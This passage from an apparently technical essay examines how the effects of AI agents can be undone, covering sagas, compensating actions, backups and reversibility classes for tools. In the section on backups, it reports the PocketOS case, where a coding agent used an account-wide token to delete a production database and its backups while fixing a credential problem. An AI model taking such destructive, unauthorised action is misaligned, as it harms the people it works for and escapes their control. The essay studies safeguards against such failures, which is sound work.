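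*Always-On Agents* reports that research on long-lived agents concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it, and that rollback is the rarest capability. The survey describes its collection as selective, not exhaustive. It also covers research, whereas all five coding tools above have a restore function. But a long-lived agent also accumulates permissions, credentials and commitments to other people. The survey argues that a commitment must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised it. Restoring an older conversation can break that link, which is another reason to keep the log outside the conversation.

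### A backup that the agent can delete

A company can also use database backups to recover data that an agent deletes. Whether this works depends on where the backups are stored and who can delete them.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations. The ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. That volume held the production database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

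Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The agent had found an account-wide access token on the user's machine. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but the older API that the agent called carried them out immediately. The call also deleted the backup entries, so PocketOS could no longer see any backups to restore.

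Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Leib reports that by 30 April both Crane and Railway's chief executive had confirmed that the data was back. Crane had publicly attacked Railway, which makes his confirmation somewhat more credible. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete. Crane had first said that PocketOS had lost three months of reservations, and Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover its recent data, but Techzine's account probably describes the situation before the recovery.

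Once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, the recovery took 30 minutes. The whole disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, and its statements suggest that the data came from there. Premise 2 requires that PocketOS be able to carry out the recovery itself, but it depended on Railway's staff.

Such help is uncertain. docrocket-mad describes a later accident in the Railway forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply said that Railway could do nothing for customers without their own backups, and docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for Railway's engineers to look again.

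Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups. That gives customers time to notice a deleted volume, but the delay doesn't apply to commands that delete tables inside the database, as in docrocket-mad's case. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* also still lists the original weakness, that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Only a copy the customer has exported elsewhere survives if the volume or project is deleted.

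A backup counts as a recovery path only if the agent can't destroy it during its run. Storing it on different hardware isn't enough if the same token can delete both copies. Railway's guide recommends scheduled exports, either to a separate Railway storage bucket or to a store outside Railway. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to the whole account, so the agent could probably have accessed a bucket in that account too. An outside store would have been safe if the agent never saw its credentials. Somebody therefore has to decide before the run that the agent may not write to the backups, which is a small declared footprint. Databases impose a similar limit automatically, because an ordinary transaction can't edit the log used to undo it.

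Railway's point-in-time recovery can reproduce the database as it was at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. It builds the restored copy next to the live database instead of overwriting it, so the customer can copy back only the missing rows and keep later work in the live database.

Backups also expire. Railway's *Backups* lists 89 days as the longest the host keeps a scheduled copy. If the outside firm in the conference example followed that schedule, and the company discovered on day 90 that some of the 40 deleted customers were real, the last scheduled copy containing them would be gone.

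### Which premises a checkpoint secures

In a project folder that only the agent and its user use, all five premises can hold. The record is complete if the tool copies the whole folder (premise 1), and the harness can write the old files back (premise 2). The user has until the copy expires to notice a mistake (premise 3). Claude Code keeps at most the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session, by default for about 30 days. Nobody else has acted on the files or edited them (premises 4 and 5).

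The last two premises hold only because the folder is private. Unlike a database, which hides uncommitted values from other users, a checkpoint doesn't hide the agent's changes. In Visual Studio Code, edits are on disk before the user has reviewed them, and any program that reads those files uses the unreviewed edits. The conference's attendee file is shared, so a colleague can read the agent's version within seconds or add names that a restore would erase.

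With a backup, premises 1 and 2 also hold for a database that the company runs, provided the agent can't delete the backup and the company can restore from it. The agent's checkpoint secures none of the five premises for the hotel, the bank or the guests. After a restore from the checkpoint, the agent may not know that it has booked a room. To cancel the booking, the company has to send the hotel a new request and pay the cancellation fee of 50.

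## Sagas and compensating actions

Cancelling the room is a compensating action. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) based a recovery method on such actions. Long transactions keep shorter ones waiting, so they proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution".

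### What a saga guarantees

Let T₁, …, Tₙ be the steps of a saga, and let Cᵢ be the compensating transaction for Tᵢ. If the steps run one after another, the saga can end in two ways:

```
T₁ T₂ … Tₙ                 every step commits
T₁ T₂ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₂ C₁      step j + 1 fails, where j < n
```

The failed step needs no compensating transaction, because each step is an ordinary database transaction and rolls back by itself. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) restated the saga model as a set of axioms in *ACTA*. They point out that the last step, Tₙ, never needs a compensating transaction either, because committing it commits the whole saga.

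The compensating transactions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the company cancelled the room before asking for the deposit back, the hotel might no longer have a booking to match to the request.

Sagas give up isolation. Once a step commits, other transactions can read and overwrite its changes, even though the saga may still fail. Other transactions can also commit between two steps of the same saga, so those steps may run against different database states. In return, a saga holds no lock for longer than one step, and its participants need no joint commit protocol. This suits the hotel, which already accepts bookings and cancellations as separate requests.

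Unlike a database transaction, a saga therefore doesn't ensure that premises 4 and 5 hold, because other people can see and use its effects from the first step.

The guarantee also covers only which transactions run, not what state they produce. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham require Cᵢ to undo Tᵢ "from a semantic point of view", but not necessarily to restore the database to its earlier state. If the company defines an apology as the compensating action for an invitation, sending 80 apologies fulfils the guarantee.

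### Going back, going forward and getting stuck

Running the compensating transactions is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system saves its position after each step, and after a failure it retries the failed step and continues. This needs no compensating transactions, but it works only if the step can succeed on a later attempt. If the mail server goes down after 30 of the 80 invitations, it is better to wait and send the other 50 than to apologise to the first 30. But if the hall is too small, repeating the booking won't help. A system can also combine the two methods by undoing a few steps and then trying an alternative, such as a different hotel.

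A compensating transaction can also fail, for example if the hotel's website is down or the program that requests the refund has a bug. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, require a compensating transaction to complete once the system has decided to start it. An ordinary transaction can either commit or abort, and compensation lets someone reverse that choice later, but they see no sense in aborting the compensation itself.

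In practice, the system retries, looks for another way to get the same result, or hands the problem to a person. Until one of these works, the saga is only partly undone. It holds no locks, so colleagues can keep working, but the budget they use may still lack the 1,200.

Retrying helps if the hotel's website is down for an hour, but not if the hotel refuses to pay the refund. Compensations must complete, and the company can enforce that rule in its own database but not at the hotel.

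### The conference as a saga

Suppose the agent reserves the room, pays the deposit, emails the guests, adds them to the attendee file and finally removes the duplicates from the customer database. In the fourth step, it opens the attendee file and finds a note that the main speaker is abroad that week. The step fails, and the saga aborts before the agent gets to the customer database. Three steps have committed and need compensating actions:

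| Step | Compensating action | Order | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁: reserve the room | cancel it | third | a fee of 50, and perhaps another customer whom the hotel turned away |
| T₂: transfer 1,200 | ask for the money back | second | nothing if the recipient pays, otherwise 1,200 |
| T₃: email 80 guests | email 80 cancellations | first | 80 people know about the plan, and some may have bought train tickets |

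The residue is whatever remains changed after an undo that counts as successful. Even if every action in the table works, the company has lost 50 and some guests may have lost more. The company knew about the fee before the run and could decide whether to risk it. It can't calculate the guests' losses on train tickets because it doesn't know who has bought one.

### Comparing the result with a run without the mistake

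Korth and colleagues compare the result of a compensation with a hypothetical execution in which the other transactions ran and the mistaken one never did. They use this baseline instead of the state before the run because the result should include other people's later work.

Let T be the mistaken transaction, C its compensating transaction, and O the other transactions that read something T had written. The compensation is sound if, from any starting state, running T, O and then C produces the same final state as running O alone. Korth and colleagues don't expect every compensation to be sound. In general, they promise only a consistent state, which may differ from the one O alone would have produced.

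In this example, the compensation is unsound. A customer has a balance of 50, and the bank deposits 100 in the account by mistake. The customer then applies for a loan. The bank approves loans for anyone with a balance of at least 120, so it approves this one and pays it into a separate account. The bank later notices the mistake and withdraws the 100.

| Event | Balance | Loan | Balance without the mistake | Loan without the mistake |
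|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | no | 50 | no |
| Mistaken deposit of 100 | 150 | no | 50 | no |
| Loan application | 150 | yes | 50 | no |
| Withdrawal of 100 | 50 | yes | 50 | no |

The balance is correct, but the customer has a loan that the bank would otherwise have refused. Somebody who checked only the account would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose that the customer deposits another 30 instead of applying for a loan. The balance goes from 50 to 150, 180 and finally 80, and 80 is also what the customer would have had without the mistake. The difference is that deposits and withdrawals commute: as with changes to the conference budget, their order doesn't matter. Assume that C exactly cancels T when it runs directly after it, and that O commutes with C. Then:

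```
T, O, C  =  T, C, O     because O and C commute
         =  O           because C cancels T
```

The condition for soundness is that the operations commute. The loan decision and the withdrawal don't, because the customer is refused if the 100 is withdrawn before they apply, but not if it is withdrawn afterwards.

Even withdrawals stop commuting if the bank forbids overdrafts. If the customer takes out 120 while the mistaken 100 is in the account, 30 is left. The bank then can't withdraw 100 without overdrawing the account, so the compensating transaction fails because of what the customer did in the meantime. Without the mistake, the bank would have refused the customer's withdrawal.

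So the company can't judge a compensating action without considering what other people do with the effect. The compensation can be sound if they only add to a value or subtract from it, but it often won't be if they read the value and make a decision based on it, as people in an office do all day.

Somebody then has to choose how to handle those decisions. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. Because of the sale, the shop may have ordered new stock from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The compensation could include cancelling the order, removing the customer from the list, and giving a full refund or store credit. The choice depends on the shop's policy, which isn't recorded in a log of old values.

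If all the other transactions were programs, one could in principle rerun them from the old state to find out what they would have done, but nobody can rerun the guests' decisions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a catalogue of what can go wrong when agents act through outside services, calls such cases "phantom compensation". In its example, a supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws. The withdrawal succeeds, but the company has no compensating action that can undo what the supplier did. The only reliable protection is to control who sees the offer before it is final.

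### Recovery after somebody else's edit

Waghmare and Sufi, whose tests showed that restoring a saved copy erases later edits, also tried two more careful ways of recovering a file. One restores the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. The other is a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to work out what the agent changed and removes only that from the current file. They ran each procedure on four versions of a small text file, and all four gave the same results:

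| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody edits the file | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| a later edit to another paragraph | later edit lost | file left as it is | agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| a later edit to the same line | later edit lost | file left as it is | file left as it is |

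Where the table has "file left as it is", the procedure has avoided damage but hasn't undone anything, and a person has to sort out the two edits.

The merge succeeds when the edits are in separate paragraphs because edits to different parts of a text commute, but it compares only the text. Suppose the agent changes the start of the conference from 9:00 to 11:00, and a colleague then adds a taxi for 10:30 two paragraphs down. Undoing the agent's change restores the 9:00 start without a conflict but leaves the taxi at 10:30, so the speaker arrives at least an hour and a half late. As in the loan example, the colleague made a decision based on a value that was later undone.

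Changes made after the agent's cause a different problem in Git, which stores work as a chain of saved versions, also called commits. The undo that Waghmare and Sufi tested moves the branch back one version. If another contributor has saved a version since the agent did, the undo removes that version from the chain and leaves the agent's mistake in place. The contributor's file stays on the disk, so the work isn't lost. Checking first that the newest version is still the agent's prevents this problem.

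The same command can undo a change incompletely even when nobody else is involved. When the agent had saved its version to complete a merge of two branches, the undo restored the files and the branch but not Git's markers for the unfinished merge.

In SQLite, a small database that stores its data in a single file, a conditional update gave the best results. To undo a change to a row, the test program wrote the old value back only if the row still contained the agent's value. This worked when nobody had changed the database since, or when somebody had changed a different row. If somebody had changed the same row, the update matched no rows and the newer value stayed in place. The program used a similar check before dropping the table that the agent had created. Because a later user had filled that table, the program left it in place, and the new row survived.

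The writers took turns in all these tests, so none of the tests covers a colleague saving a change between the check and the restoration. A conditional update in a database avoids this gap because it checks and writes in one operation, but a program that compares a file and then overwrites it has no such protection.

### The order of the steps

A saga can contain a step that nobody can undo, if it comes at the right point. Research in the early 1990s on transactions across several databases provided the vocabulary for this. A step is compensatable if it has a compensating action. It is retriable if it is certain to succeed when the system repeats it often enough. A step that is neither is a pivot, which may fail for good and, if it succeeds, can't be taken back. The safe order is:

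```
compensatable steps  →  pivot  →  retriable steps
```

If any step up to and including the pivot fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already committed, all of which have one. Once the pivot has committed, the system continues to the end, because all the remaining steps will eventually succeed. The saga therefore ends with either every step completed or every committed step compensated.

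The agent organising the conference chose a poor order. Reserving the room is compensatable at a cost of 50. If the deposit isn't refundable, paying it is the pivot. Sending the invitations is retriable, as long as a retry doesn't email the same guest twice. The agent should therefore have reserved the room, checked the attendee file, paid the deposit and then sent the invitations. The speaker's absence would have cost the company 50, and no guest would have heard of the conference.

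Running steps in parallel can also cause problems for agents. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has 1,500 euros for a trip and, to save time, books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget by 100 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If it had booked the hotel first, it would have found that the remaining 800 euros could not cover the flight, and cancelled the hotel without buying a useless ticket.

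No order is safe for a saga with two pivots, because the first may commit before the second fails, and the saga then can't go backward or forward. Suppose the company has to pay a non-refundable deposit to the hotel and sign a binding contract with a particular speaker. If it pays the deposit first and the speaker declines, it can't get the money back or make the speaker accept. If it signs the speaker first, the hotel may give the room to somebody else, and the company then owes the speaker a fee for a conference that has no venue.

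The company can avoid this problem only by changing one of the steps. If any of a dozen speakers would do, finding a speaker is close to retriable, even though hiring this particular one is not. If the hotel holds the room for 24 hours without a deposit, the company can sign the speaker in that time, and at worst it misses the deadline. Or the hotel and the speaker could both promise to wait for a joint decision, as in two-phase commit. Trofimov and Novikov find the same limit for agents' tools. Software that sits above several independent tools can't guarantee that either all or none of their irreversible effects happen unless the tools take part in such a protocol.

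A programmer who writes a saga knows all its steps and can sort them beforehand. An agent usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so it may pay the deposit without knowing that a later step is a second pivot.

### Sagas for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) deals with this by planning first and booking afterwards. In its main example, language-model agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin, Cologne and back for at most $5,000. Separate agents handle flights, hotels, trains, the budget and the itinerary. They propose itineraries until the user chooses one. Before making any bookings, the system turns the chosen itinerary into a saga of five bookings and defines a compensating cancellation for each, following the rules and fees of the airline, hotel or railway.

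Korth and colleagues observed that software can sometimes derive a compensating transaction from the original program, the database and the log, but that in other cases a programmer has to write it in advance. An agent's compensating action needs similar information, which a language model may no longer be able to retrieve by the time something fails. SagaLLM therefore keeps a record outside the models' conversations. For each operation, it contains the inputs, outputs, the agent's reasons, the inverse operation and anything the inverse requires, such as a confirmation number or a cancellation deadline. A graph shows which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions.

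Compensation starts when an operation fails or its result doesn't pass a check. Some checks cover a single agent's output, such as whether the hotel dates span the whole stay, and others cover several agents' outputs, such as whether the train leaves after the flight arrives. The system corrects the output if the problem is small. For a serious problem, it follows the graph to find the bookings that depend on the failed one, cancels them, and replans only that part of the trip.

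Chang and Geng write that a failed sequence ends in a "compensated return to the original state". Their own travel example shows that this is too strong, because a traveller who cancels a flight and pays a fee has less money than before. They also list isolation among the requirements, although they adopted sagas in order to relax it.

In experiments from March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four language models (Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1) two scheduling problems and a version of each in which something goes wrong partway. The experiments didn't involve any bookings. In one problem, a family has to collect relatives and cook a turkey in time for dinner at 6 p.m. In the second version of that problem, one relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, cut the preparation of the side dishes from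 two hours to 90 minutes, and moved dinner to 6:30.

In the other problem, friends have to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver called Pat leave for the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although he had arrived there at 12:40. The model had rewritten the past. SagaLLM's remedy is a log of completed actions that no agent can change, together with a rule for journeys already under way:

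```
new travel time = time already driven + M × time still to drive
```

Here M is the factor by which the accident slows traffic. Pat left the airport at 12:50 on a 40-minute drive, so by 1 p.m. he had driven for 10 minutes and had 30 left. The new travel time is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes, and he arrives at 2:30. If he had already passed the accident, the delay wouldn't affect him. Chang and Geng argue that a good system should find out whether he has passed it before changing the plan.

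The SagaLLM paper claims that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly. But o1 also produced a workable schedule, in which Pat arrives at 2:30, the time the rule gives. The paper criticizes o1 for not asking where Pat was, which is a fair point about precision but doesn't make the schedule wrong. The evidence consists of single schedules, with no success rates over repeated trials, and all four models are now old.

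The tests support keeping a log outside the conversation, as Zheng and colleagues also proposed for restored agents. They provide no evidence about the kind of compensating actions that matter for the conference, because "compensation" in these experiments means crossing out entries in a timetable, with no risk of a fee or a refused refund.

### Payments that nobody can confirm

A saga also assumes that the system knows which steps have committed. If the connection drops during the transfer of the 1,200, it doesn't. Trofimov and Novikov separate what has happened in the world from what the agent's software has observed. In the world, the bank has either made the transfer or not. The software's observation is "unknown", and it has to choose what to do next:

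| What the software does | If the bank made the transfer | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| repeats the request | the company pays twice | correct |
| assumes success and carries on | correct | the deposit is missing |
| compensates with a refund | correct | somebody refunds money that nobody paid |
| gives up without a refund | the 1,200 stays paid | correct |

The software has observed the same thing in both columns, so any fixed rule leads it to take the same action in both. Any action it takes will be wrong in one of the columns. It can avoid a wrong choice by waiting, but then it never finishes the task.

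Trofimov and Novikov count a refund as an error if it is issued while the outcome of the transfer is unknown, even when the transfer turns out to have happened. In their view, such a refund relies on a guess, and a correct guess doesn't make the procedure safe.

Databases in a two-phase commit can also be left in doubt about the outcome, but only until their recovery protocol resolves it. An outside service runs no such protocol with its customers, so the outcome stays unknown unless the service offers a way to find out. It can accept an idempotency key and return the original outcome, let customers query a request's status, or issue a receipt that survives a crash. It can also offer a refund operation that checks whether the payment took place. "Refund payment 17 if it exists" is safe to send whether or not the payment went through, unlike "send back 1,200".

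A status check helps only if its answer is final. If the bank replies that it has no such payment while the agent's first request is still on its way, the agent may pay again, and both requests then go through.

Standard descriptions of agents' tools include little of this information. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. MCP lets a tool's provider set four yes-or-no hints, one of which marks a call as safe to repeat. None of the hints covers how to look up a call's outcome or which action compensates for it. A revision in November 2025 added an experimental feature that gives the caller a handle for checking on a long-running task, but the handle can get lost like any other reply.

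Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 26.0% had none of the four hints. One publisher, which set all four hints on every tool, supplied 45% of the collection. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%. Trofimov and Novikov read the descriptions but didn't call the tools, so some services may be safer than they appear. For example, a payment tool can accept an idempotency key as an ordinary input, but an agent's developers then have to learn this separately for each tool.

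Existing agent systems only partly fill the gap. Trofimov and Novikov compared six of them with their catalogue, based on what each system's designers state. RAC adds compensating actions to agents but doesn't address unknown outcomes. Cordon and Atomix, which hold some effects back until the end of a task, partly address unknown outcomes and rely on tools that are safe to call twice. If the bank's transfer tool isn't safe to call twice, and the bank offers no way to look up the payment, someone at the company has to phone the bank to find out whether there is a deposit to recover.

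## Which effects can be undone, by whom and for how long

Suppose the bank confirms on the phone that the transfer went through. The company knows exactly what it wants back, but it can't take 1,200 out of somebody else's account. "Can the company undo this?" then has no yes-or-no answer, because it depends on what the recipient does. Four narrower questions are more useful:

1. Has anybody recorded the old state?
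2. Who has the authority to restore it?
3. Until when can they do so?
4. What stays changed afterwards?

Effects fall into three groups. Restoring the attendee file from a saved copy is exact restoration if nobody else has read or edited the file in the meantime. Cancelling the room is compensation, because the fee of 50 is not recovered. An effect is irreversible if the company cannot remove it or compensate for it.

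The same effect can be easier or harder to undo depending on when it is undone and who undoes it, so a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects are reversible. A booking that costs 50 to cancel today may cost the full price the night before the conference. The hotel can waive that fee, but the company that made the booking can't.

### Messages

After a user clicks Send, Gmail shows an "Undo" button for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). Gmail waits that long before sending the message, according to Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?*, so the button cancels the message before it has any effect. After the wait, users have no other way to recall it (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*). The agent in the conference example finds the note about the speaker only after it has sent the invitations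 and opened the attendee file, so 30 seconds would probably not be enough. Staging applies the same kind of delay to a whole task.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, can recall messages that have already arrived by deleting them from the recipients' mailboxes. Users can recall even messages that the recipient has read, unless an administrator switches this off. Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* gives the default time limit for a recall as 365 days.

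Authority is the harder problem. A company can recall messages from its own employees' mailboxes because it controls them. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* rules out recalls over the internet or across organisations, and in earlier answers to users Microsoft gave privacy and legal reasons for this. Microsoft has since announced, in *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, a way for organisations to let trusted outside organisations recall messages from their users' mailboxes, with a rollout planned for August and September 2026. The recipient's administrator must first put the sender's organisation on a list, so the recipient's side still has the authority. If 30 of the 80 guests work for the company, it can delete their invitations by itself, but it needs outside permission to delete the other 50.

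A deleted invitation also leaves traces. The recipient may have read or printed the message before a successful recall (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall*, 2023). If the mailbox is under a legal hold, Exchange keeps a copy for investigators. An organisation can also choose to notify recipients of a recall (Microsoft, *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates*, 2024), so a guest who never opened the invitation might learn of it from the notice.

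Nobody can make a reader forget a message, and a correction only adds information. A guest who gets an invitation and then a cancellation has learned that the company planned a conference and dropped it.

A correction can compensate for a message that is wrong or out of date, but not for one that discloses confidential information. The main danger of a mistaken invitation is that guests turn up or spend money on travel, and a cancellation prevents most of that if it arrives early enough. But if the agent had attached a list of salaries, the harm would be that the recipients now knew them, and a second email asking people to ignore the list would only draw attention to it.

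### Payments

Money is easier to restore than knowledge, because any 1,200 is as good as the original 1,200. The old state is also easy to record, but the company usually lacks the authority to take the money back.

If the agent paid the hotel by card and the hotel refuses a refund, the company can dispute the payment through the bank that issued the card, and the bank may reclaim the money even if the hotel objects. Card networks set a deadline for disputes and limit the grounds to cases such as a payment the cardholder didn't authorise or goods that never arrived. An agent's mistake fits these grounds poorly, because the company gave the agent the card and the hotel did reserve the room.

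An instant bank transfer usually arrives within seconds and is then final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient generally has to agree. The 1,200 paid to the hotel is therefore easier to recover if the company pays by card, because a third party can sometimes overrule the hotel. The company gets this advantage only if it chooses card payment before the run.

*Revisable by Design* classes a ticket you can cancel for a fee as compensable and a settled payment as irreversible. It argues that a better model or planner can't make either easier to reverse. Only different tools can, such as a booking service that adds a cancellation function or a workflow that leaves the irreversible steps until last.

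A full refund may not undo all the harm. If the missing 1,200 causes the company's next payment to fail, returning the money a week later doesn't restore the trust of the supplier who went unpaid. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a payment's consequences aren't necessarily limited just because a refund operation exists. When they reviewed their ratings of agents' tools, they left two tools from the payment company Stripe unrated, one that sets up a recipient and one that converts currency, because they lacked evidence about how the tools work.

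### Deletions

Deletion in an outside service often happens in stages, and who can reverse it changes at each stage. For the first 30 days, the company can restore the 40 customer records from the bin without asking anyone. After that, it depends on the provider having a backup and being willing to search it, as PocketOS depended on its host's staff. Once the last backup has expired, nobody can restore the records. The agent can also skip the 30-day stage by emptying the bin or calling a function that deletes records permanently.

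If the bin is empty, the company can retype the customers from a printed list if it has one, but this often isn't an exact inverse of deleting them. In *POLAR*'s example, rebooking a cancelled flight produces a new reservation number, so the system treats rebooking as compensation. The 40 customers would probably also get new numbers, while their invoices would still refer to the previous ones.

Some tools delete things although their names don't suggest it. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and tried to get the text back:

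| What the page had saved | Closed tab reopened in Chromium or Firefox | Closed tab reopened in Safari | Address opened afresh in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (plain text box) | full text | nothing | nothing |
| every edit (plain text box) | full text | full text | full text |
| only the first edit (plain text box) | full text | first edit | first edit |
| nothing (editor with formatting) | nothing | nothing | nothing |

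The action is the same in every row, but the result ranges from full recovery to none. An agent that only knows it is about to "close a tab" can't tell which row applies. The browsers may not be the only cause of the differences between columns, because the researchers ran Safari on an ordinary desktop and automated the other two without a visible window. Each entry also rests on only two drafts, tested twice. An empty form shows only that these ways of recovering the text failed, so the text may still be on the disk.

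### Classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi turn such distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent:

| Class | Condition | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | the call changes nothing outside the agent | act |
| R1, restorable | there is a full record of the old state, the agent's user can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | act, then report it |
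| R2, compensable | a known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | nobody can recall the effect or make it good | never act alone |

A call belongs to the class of its worst effect, and a call to an unknown tool counts as R4. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out also counts as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

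*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four types: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It describes an idempotent action as one that doesn't change the world, but its formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once. The verbal definition is the one to use, because deleting a customer satisfies the formula even though the first deletion removes the customer.

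*POLAR* assigns a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means irreversible. Applied to the conference, the three classifications would give roughly these results:

| Effect | Waghmare and Sufi | *Revisable by Design* | *POLAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit to the attendee file, with a saved copy | R1 | reversible | close to 1 |
| room reservation with a fee of 50 | R2 | compensable | reduced by the fee |
| final transfer of 1,200 | R3 if the recipient may return it, otherwise R4 | irreversible | 0 |
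| 80 invitations | R4 | compensable | 0 |
| 40 deletions, with a 30-day bin | R1 until the bin is empty | reversible until then | close to 1 until then |

They disagree most about the invitations. The test in *Revisable by Design* is whether a further action leads to a result the user accepts, and a correction often does. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. I think the first view is more useful for an invitation, but the second is clearly right for a list of salaries. A class assigned to the "send email" tool can't separate the two cases, because they differ in the message text.

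Waghmare and Sufi's rule is also awkward because it excludes notifications that a change triggers incidentally. If the agent edits a calendar entry and the calendar emails all the invitees, the edit keeps its lower class, even though the invitees learn as much as they would from a direct message. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that anyone who counts every such notification will assign higher classes.

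### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used their classes to build a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. The researchers wrote and checked these draft labels with the help of AI. They describe the counts as judgments about the tools, not measurements of what happens when agents use them.

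Waghmare and Sufi compared the registry with the protocol's own hints by translating the hints into their classes. A tool marked as read-only became R0, and any other tool marked as dealing with the outside world became R4. Among the remaining tools, those marked as destructive became R3 and the others R1. Hints were available for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the resulting class differed from the one in the registry.

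Because the hints don't cover compensation, they couldn't classify any tool as R2, so they differed from the registry on all 13 tools with that label. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask a person first. Under the hints, the agent would not ask about 20 tools for which the registry requires it, and would ask about 41 for which the registry doesn't. Ten tools that the registry labels irreversible had a read-only hint. The comparison can't show whether the hints or the registry are right in any of these cases.

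Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 of them, and matched the registry's label on 75. The overall figure hides a pattern:

| Registry label | Tools reviewed | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 |

Where the ratings differed, the new one was higher in 67 cases and lower in six. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved ratings that an AI had proposed for 139 of the tools, so the match rate measures neither accuracy nor agreement between independent people. The pattern is still plausible, because a tool's description often shows that it only reads data or that it sends something to strangers, but rarely shows whether an outsider will see a change or who will be able to reverse it. The researchers name both of these as sources of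 disagreement. To replace a footprint, undo would have to work for the tools in the middle of the table, where the two sets of ratings hardly agree.

### Counting reversible tools

*Revisable by Design* gives each task a reversibility ratio, based on the tools available to the agent:

```
            number of tools that are idempotent or reversible
ratio  =  -----------------------------------------------------
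                      number of available tools
```

Suppose the conference agent has six tools, which let it search for venues, read calendars, edit a private file, reserve a room, transfer money and send email. The first three are idempotent or reversible, so the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. The paper concludes that a run of n actions should contain on average at least (1 − ratio) × n actions with unavoidable costs, or 50 in a run of 100.

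That follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent that makes 97 searches and then reserves one room, makes one transfer and sends one email to everybody has taken three such actions. If it sends 80 separate emails instead, it has taken 82. The ratio is the same in both cases because it depends only on which tools the agent has.

The classes proved useful in the paper's experiments, which examine what happens when a user changes the instructions in the middle of a run. In one case, the agent is planning an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. The proposed method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It keeps everything done before that action, reverses what it can of the rest, and plans again from that point.

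The main test used DeepSeek-V3, and a second model graded the results from 1 to 5. The method scored 3.07 and discarded 0.78 finished actions per run. Restarting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance, but discarded 11.41. The tools were simulated, and the designers had already labelled each one with its class, so the experiment did not test the step that Waghmare and Sufi found hardest.

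### Looking for an inverse before acting

*POLAR* checks for an inverse before it lets a call through. Somebody who knows the field first lists, for each tool, which other tools can reverse its effect and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a change, the program searches the list for inverse actions, starting with the most recent change, and compares their conditions with the current data. Each step of the resulting plan gets a score:

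| How the effect can end | Score |
|---|---|
| another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| the tool can reverse its own effect if a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| another tool compensates for it, with a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| the call uses something up for good | 0 |
| the call has an effect on outsiders | 0 |

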